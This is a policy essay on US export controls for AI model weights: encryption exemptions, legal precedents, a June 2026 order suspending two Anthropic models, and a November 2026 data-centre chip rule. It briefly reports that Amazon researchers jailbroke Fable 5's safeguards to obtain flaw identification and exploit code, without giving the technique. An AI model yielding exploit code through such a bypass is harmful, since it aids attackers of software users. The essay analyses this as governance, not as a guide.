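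The 2025 control on model weights was unlikely to have unintentionally covered so many people, because nobody trains a model with 10^26 operations without knowing it, whereas a researcher working alone may discover a software flaw.

German prosecutors have used export law against former managers of a spyware company. In 2017 researchers found the spyware FinSpy on a fake website aimed at members of Turkey's opposition. Campaign groups filed a criminal complaint in Germany in 2019, and in 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling the program to Turkey without an export licence. By then the companies involved were insolvent.

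Investigators had a sample of the spyware because it had to reach its victims' phones. If a thief used a stolen AI model to write spyware, a victim's phone would contain the spyware but not the model's weights.

### When encrypted data does not count as an export

Companies often store data in several countries, so a strict reading of export law would make ordinary cloud storage very difficult. Since September 2016 the EAR have therefore exempted some encrypted transfers. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software does not count as an export if it meets these conditions:

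- The data stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, or between their secure networks within their own countries.
- Nobody else, including the cloud company, receives the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
- The sender does not intentionally store the data in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo.

The exemption would probably have applied to weights, because BIS classified them as technology (the "E" in ECCN 4E091). An American developer could have kept an encrypted backup in Ireland without a licence, as long as nobody there could decrypt it. The developer would have needed permission to send the key to someone abroad if it knew that doing so would lead to an unlicensed release of the weights.

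The chips in a data centre that runs the model, however, normally have to decrypt the weights. The exemption covers technology only while it remains encrypted, so it would probably not have let a developer serve customers from Frankfurt without a licence or another exception. A developer using protected hardware could have argued that the weights never became readable to anyone in Germany. The exemption's wording dates from 2016 and does not address that kind of chip, so BIS would have had to decide whether the exemption applied.

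The exemption also gives developers a reason to encrypt their backups well, which would help protect them from theft. The exemption would not have helped 3D Systems against BIS's charges over exports to Germany, because the last of those exports took place in June 2016, before the exemption began.

### Which precedent closed weights resemble

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes frontier models as "hard to control using conventional legal mechanisms like export controls". The older cases suggest that how hard an item is to control depends mainly on who holds it and whether it is already public. The table compares those cases with closed weights. The file sizes are rough estimates, and the one for weights assumes a model as large as Kimi K3.

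| Item | Who held it | Already public? | File size | Useful without further help? | How violations came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP's business software | Many customers and resellers | No, but widely sold | Megabytes to gigabytes | Yes, though customers wanted updates | Internal audits, whistleblowers, then the company's disclosure |
| 3D Systems' drawings | Customers, Quickparts and possible suppliers | No | Megabytes | Yes, to a skilled manufacturer | A customer's tip |
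| Cadence's design tools | Many chip companies | No, but widely sold | Gigabytes | Mostly not, without licence keys | Company lawyers' checks and a subpoena |
| Roth's research data | A small research team | No | Megabytes | Yes, to a specialist | A university official and an airport inspection |
| PGP | Anyone who wanted it | Yes | Under a megabyte | Yes | Open publication |
| Intrusion software | Spyware companies and some researchers | Partly | Megabytes | For a while, until victims' devices are patched | Samples found by researchers |
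| Closed weights | A few developers and hosts | No | 1.4 to 5.6 terabytes | Yes, with enough chips | Access logs, unusual traffic, informants, or a copy that appears in public |

Closed weights most resemble Cadence's chip design technology. In both cases, a company owns the technology, keeps it secret for commercial reasons and has a large lawful business to lose. Its lawyers and engineers can also notice a suspicious transfer. It also helps enforcement that fewer companies hold weights, and that a file of more than a terabyte is much more conspicuous than a drawing attached to an email.

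Model weights differ from Cadence's software once the file has been transferred. Cadence's customer needed keys, equipment and support for years, and each transaction gave someone another chance to ask who the customer really was. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone reports any one illegal transaction, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent over 56 transactions, the number BIS listed for the university, compared with 5 per cent for a single copy of a model.

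A buyer who wanted every new version would risk a report with each transfer. If four versions came out each year for three years, the chance of at least one report would rise to 46 per cent. But that report might come after the twelfth transfer, and the buyer would still have all twelve models.

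## What the June 2026 order and the November 2026 rule showed

SAP, Cadence and 3D Systems were penalised years after their first violations, but in June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic obeyed an export order within hours. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, and it switched both off worldwide. In November BIS removed the control on weights from its regulations. Both events bear on whether such a control can work, but less directly than they seem to, because the order concerned use of the models and nobody had accused Anthropic of sending the weights anywhere.

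### Three letters in eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein,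 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, which is that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak and a handful of minor flaws.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, without publishing a rule, that it needs a licence for named items or recipients. Lutnick demanded "an individually-validated license" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain the risk further.

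The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff |
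|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for every foreign person | Licence required for every foreign person | Licence required for both models |
| 26 June | No licence for listed organisations and their foreign employees | No change | Licence required for Fable 5 only |
| 30 June | Requirement withdrawn | Requirement withdrawn | Requirement withdrawn |

The list of 26 June covered American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

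Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations even after the licence requirement ended, while Anthropic kept negotiating with the government about its partners abroad. The company had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reinstating it and provided for no hearing or appeal.

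People still disagree about whether the jailbreak justified any of this. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. More than 80 cybersecurity executives said in an open letter that the threat was overstated. Anthropic says eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. If the result holds, the order kept very little from foreign intelligence services, which could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

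### The two legal grounds

The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

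Neither ground fitted the order well. Section 744.22 concerns named countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, including those from countries such as Canada. On the first ground, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act prescribes for emerging technologies. Their letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), also asked whether any other developer had received such an order and what Anthropic would have to do to get it lifted.

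Lutnick did not rely on ECCN 4E091, an unlikely route because it did not cover use of a model through an API. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, also considers that route unlikely, but because BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. That reason is weaker because the text was still in the regulations.

The main legal difficulty was whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export. Export law treats giving someone technology as a "release" of it, but a Fable 5 user only sends questions and gets answers, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and these were still on its website in June 2026. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed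 the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt about existing law.

The Commerce Department could answer that access amounts to release because of distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it. The analogy helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might invoke an exemption for widely disseminated software. That seems harder to argue, because Anthropic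 had let the public use its software without distributing the software itself.

Rozenshtein separates control over weights from control over answers and control over access. Answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item, but that would not obviously justify banning all foreign use. Weights fit the category most clearly, he writes, because they are "the actual technology item itself". So the doubts about the June order don't apply to a control on weights. If Lutnick had ordered Anthropic not to send copies of Mythos 5 to data centres abroad, there would have been little argument about what counts as a release.

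No court had settled the question when the order ended. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Lutnick withdrew it a week later.

### What switching off a service can show about weights

Every user of Fable 5 depended on Anthropic for every answer. When Anthropic shut the model down, legitimate customers, such as a bank in Toronto, lost access at the same moment as any spy using a false account. The shutdown also cut off customers who used the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

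If an intruder had copied the weights to a server abroad on 10 June, the letter would not have affected that copy. The intruder could have kept using the model even if Anthropic had closed every account. The order tested only whether the government can control access through a company that cooperates, so it provides no evidence for or against the claim about controlling weights that have escaped.

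The June 2026 order bears on the compliance claim, the view that lawful holders will ignore a control or quietly work around it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company still withdrew its two newest models on the evening it received the order. Defenders of export controls can fairly cite this as a case of a developer obeying a costly order that it thought was wrong.

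But compliance was unusually easy to check, because any customer or official could see whether Fable 5 responded. By contrast, the government would have had to look at transfer logs to check whether a developer had kept a promise not to send weights to a data centre in Singapore. Anthropic also had particular reasons to be careful. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using its models, the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, and it was fighting that label in court. A company on better terms with the administration might have risked asking for more time.

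The treatment of foreign staff has a closer parallel in the weight control. Lutnick's first letter lacked the 2025 rule's exemption for permanent employees, and Rozenshtein warned that the order might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5. His reversal suggests that a control on a frontier developer in practice needs an exemption like the one in the 2025 rule.

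### The problem of sorting users

The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can count machines by serial number and visit the buildings that house them. People use a hosted model through accounts they open with an email address. Anthropic did not ask for their nationality. Foreign users can hide their location with commercial software, and Americans can forward the model's answers to anyone. R Street concludes that the deemed-export part of the order made compliance "completely impossible".

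The shutdown shows that this claim is too strong, since Anthropic did comply, but it could not block only foreign users. Suppose that 100 million of the model's users were foreign and that a hurried identity check would have stopped 99 per cent of them. A million would still have got through, and BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, so the safe course is to turn everyone away.

The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by naming organisations. A listed organisation's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 too, so Anthropic no longer had to know its users' citizenship. A control on weights would work in much the same way, because a developer sends copies of its model to only a handful of hosts and large customers and can spend weeks checking each one first. R Street's objection is therefore strong against nationality rules for a mass-market service and weak against licences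 for weights. Only its point about forwarding still applies, and the problem is more serious for weights. An American who forwards Fable 5's answers shares only those answers, but an employee of a licensed host can give away the model itself by forwarding the weights, as a Mistral customer's employee did.

Anthropic's service also had a physical chokepoint, because it ran on servers that the company could stop. Weights have such a chokepoint only while they stay on machines whose operators obey the law.

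### The cost to allies

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, allied companies and governments had no notice of the shutdown and no redress under their contracts. They argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the order demonstrated a risk of depending on American suppliers that had previously been theoretical. At the G7 summit in June, with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI at the table, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer along with their foreign customers if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. The National Law Review notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

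Several commentators thought the quick reversal did not repair the damage. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called American policy volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance. Fortune (2026) judged that potential customers, especially in Europe, now had to recognise that it might be unwise to rely on American models for anything essential.

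Much of this damage came from how Lutnick wrote the order. The 2025 rule had favoured allied countries and left API access alone, whereas the June order treated London and Beijing alike and cut off the API. A narrower control might alarm allies less, but now that the US government has switched off a service by letter, they may be less willing to believe that the next control will stay narrow.

Critics also object that Lutnick singled out one company. R Street notes that the same jailbreak technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he did not restrict, and that the order came during Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. On 26 June, however, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners at the government's request, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.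 The two companies therefore ended June under rather similar limits, although the government had ordered Anthropic's. A request is quick, but a company's competitors and customers can't tell from it what the rule is.

### Whether customers moved to Chinese models

Four days after the shutdown, Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order might greatly help open models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. US officials cannot switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. According to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said that banning Fable 5 while selling China the chips to build its own version was "a gift to China". Politis also reported that Microsoft and other companies were considering how to offer Chinese models on their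 platforms.

These are predictions and plans. The best figure on actual use comes from The National Law Review, which reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to many different models. That share can't measure the effect of an eighteen-day shutdown, because Chinese open models had already been gaining users for a year and a half. OpenRouter's customers are also a poor sample of companies in general, since they choose the service in order to switch between models. To isolate the order's effect, someone would have to compare similar customers' choices before and after 12 June, ideally including some who had never used Anthropic.

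Customers who did switch for security work would have lost some capability. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3 that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the task was to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison applies more to Mythos 5's approved users than to the public using Fable 5. Ordinary programmers would have lost less, since K3 led a major coding leaderboard when Moonshot released it in July.

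### The rule of November 2026

All this time the weight control stayed in the regulations, unenforced. In May 2026 the GAO concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The department had sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February but withdrew it in March. It then promised a new version by the end of September and published it on 19 November.

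BIS was mainly trying to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not lawfully buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after BIS tightened its controls on China. Data centres there could rent the chips to Chinese customers without shipping them anywhere.

The new section 744.24 of the EAR applies to advanced chips sent to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An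 Nvidia H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

BIS counts data centres that work as a single pool together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting its chips between buildings. Exporters must find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the centre refuses to tell them, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Centres already above the threshold had 90 days to get a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, as online shops do. It also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil and four countries in South-East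 Asia.

The threshold seriously hinders training a model but only slightly hinders running a stolen copy. With 750 H100s at 40 per cent of the peak speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. A large data centre could rent 750 H200s to a Chinese company as a minor part of its business and stay within the limit. On the earlier assumptions about a model the size of Kimi K3 at eight bits per parameter, those chips could handle about 1,800 tasks at once. That would be plenty for an intelligence service, renting through a front company, to search software for flaws. The November rule therefore does more to slow a rival's own training than to make stolen weights useless, and slower training gives the rival a somewhat stronger reason to steal.

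In one respect the rule comes closer to controlling access to models than ECCN 4E091 did. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in the preamble that the licence requirement extends to data centres whose customers supply advanced models to a Chinese company, even if those customers are not Chinese. An American developer that served a large Chinese client from rented chips in Malaysia might fall under this requirement.

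The legal doubt resembles the one in June. WilmerHale notes that BIS campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law, and that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule without it. BIS is on firmer ground than Lutnick was, because chips are undoubtedly items that it may control and someone has to ship them. In its boldest claim, BIS maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although data centres have built businesses on doing so.

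### Why BIS removed the control on weights

When BIS gave up the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said the rule burdened industry, offended trading partners relegated to a second tier and "stifled American innovation" (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*). These complaints were about the whole rule, which dealt mostly with chips. In November 2026 BIS said that the rule had never been enforced. That statement describes BIS's own decision in 2025 and is not a finding that enforcement would have failed. Holland & Knight, WilmerHale and Legal 500 do not report BIS saying that weights are too easy to copy or too hard to trace.

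The removal of 4E091 could reflect a belief that weights can't be controlled, a preference for private letters over published rules, or a wish to clear away the previous administration's work. BIS rewrote its chip controls in great detail but put nothing in place of the control on weights, which suggests it may not have thought such a control valuable. But the department's other actions in 2026 make it hard to believe that officials had given up on controlling models. In January it set conditions on sales of H200-class chips to China. According to The National Law Review, one condition was that cloud companies receiving the chips commit not to transfer the weights of models trained on them. In June Lutnick stretched export law further than BIS ever had in order to restrict two models.

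The Commerce Department can probably still restrict weights without 4E091. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, so Lutnick could send another developer a letter requiring a licence before it exported a particular model's weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS instead define the models it is concerned about and publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the main list. Developers would then know in advance whether they needed a licence. With letters alone, BIS can forbid a transfer only if it learns of the plan beforehand, whereas under 4E091 the developer had to apply for a licence.
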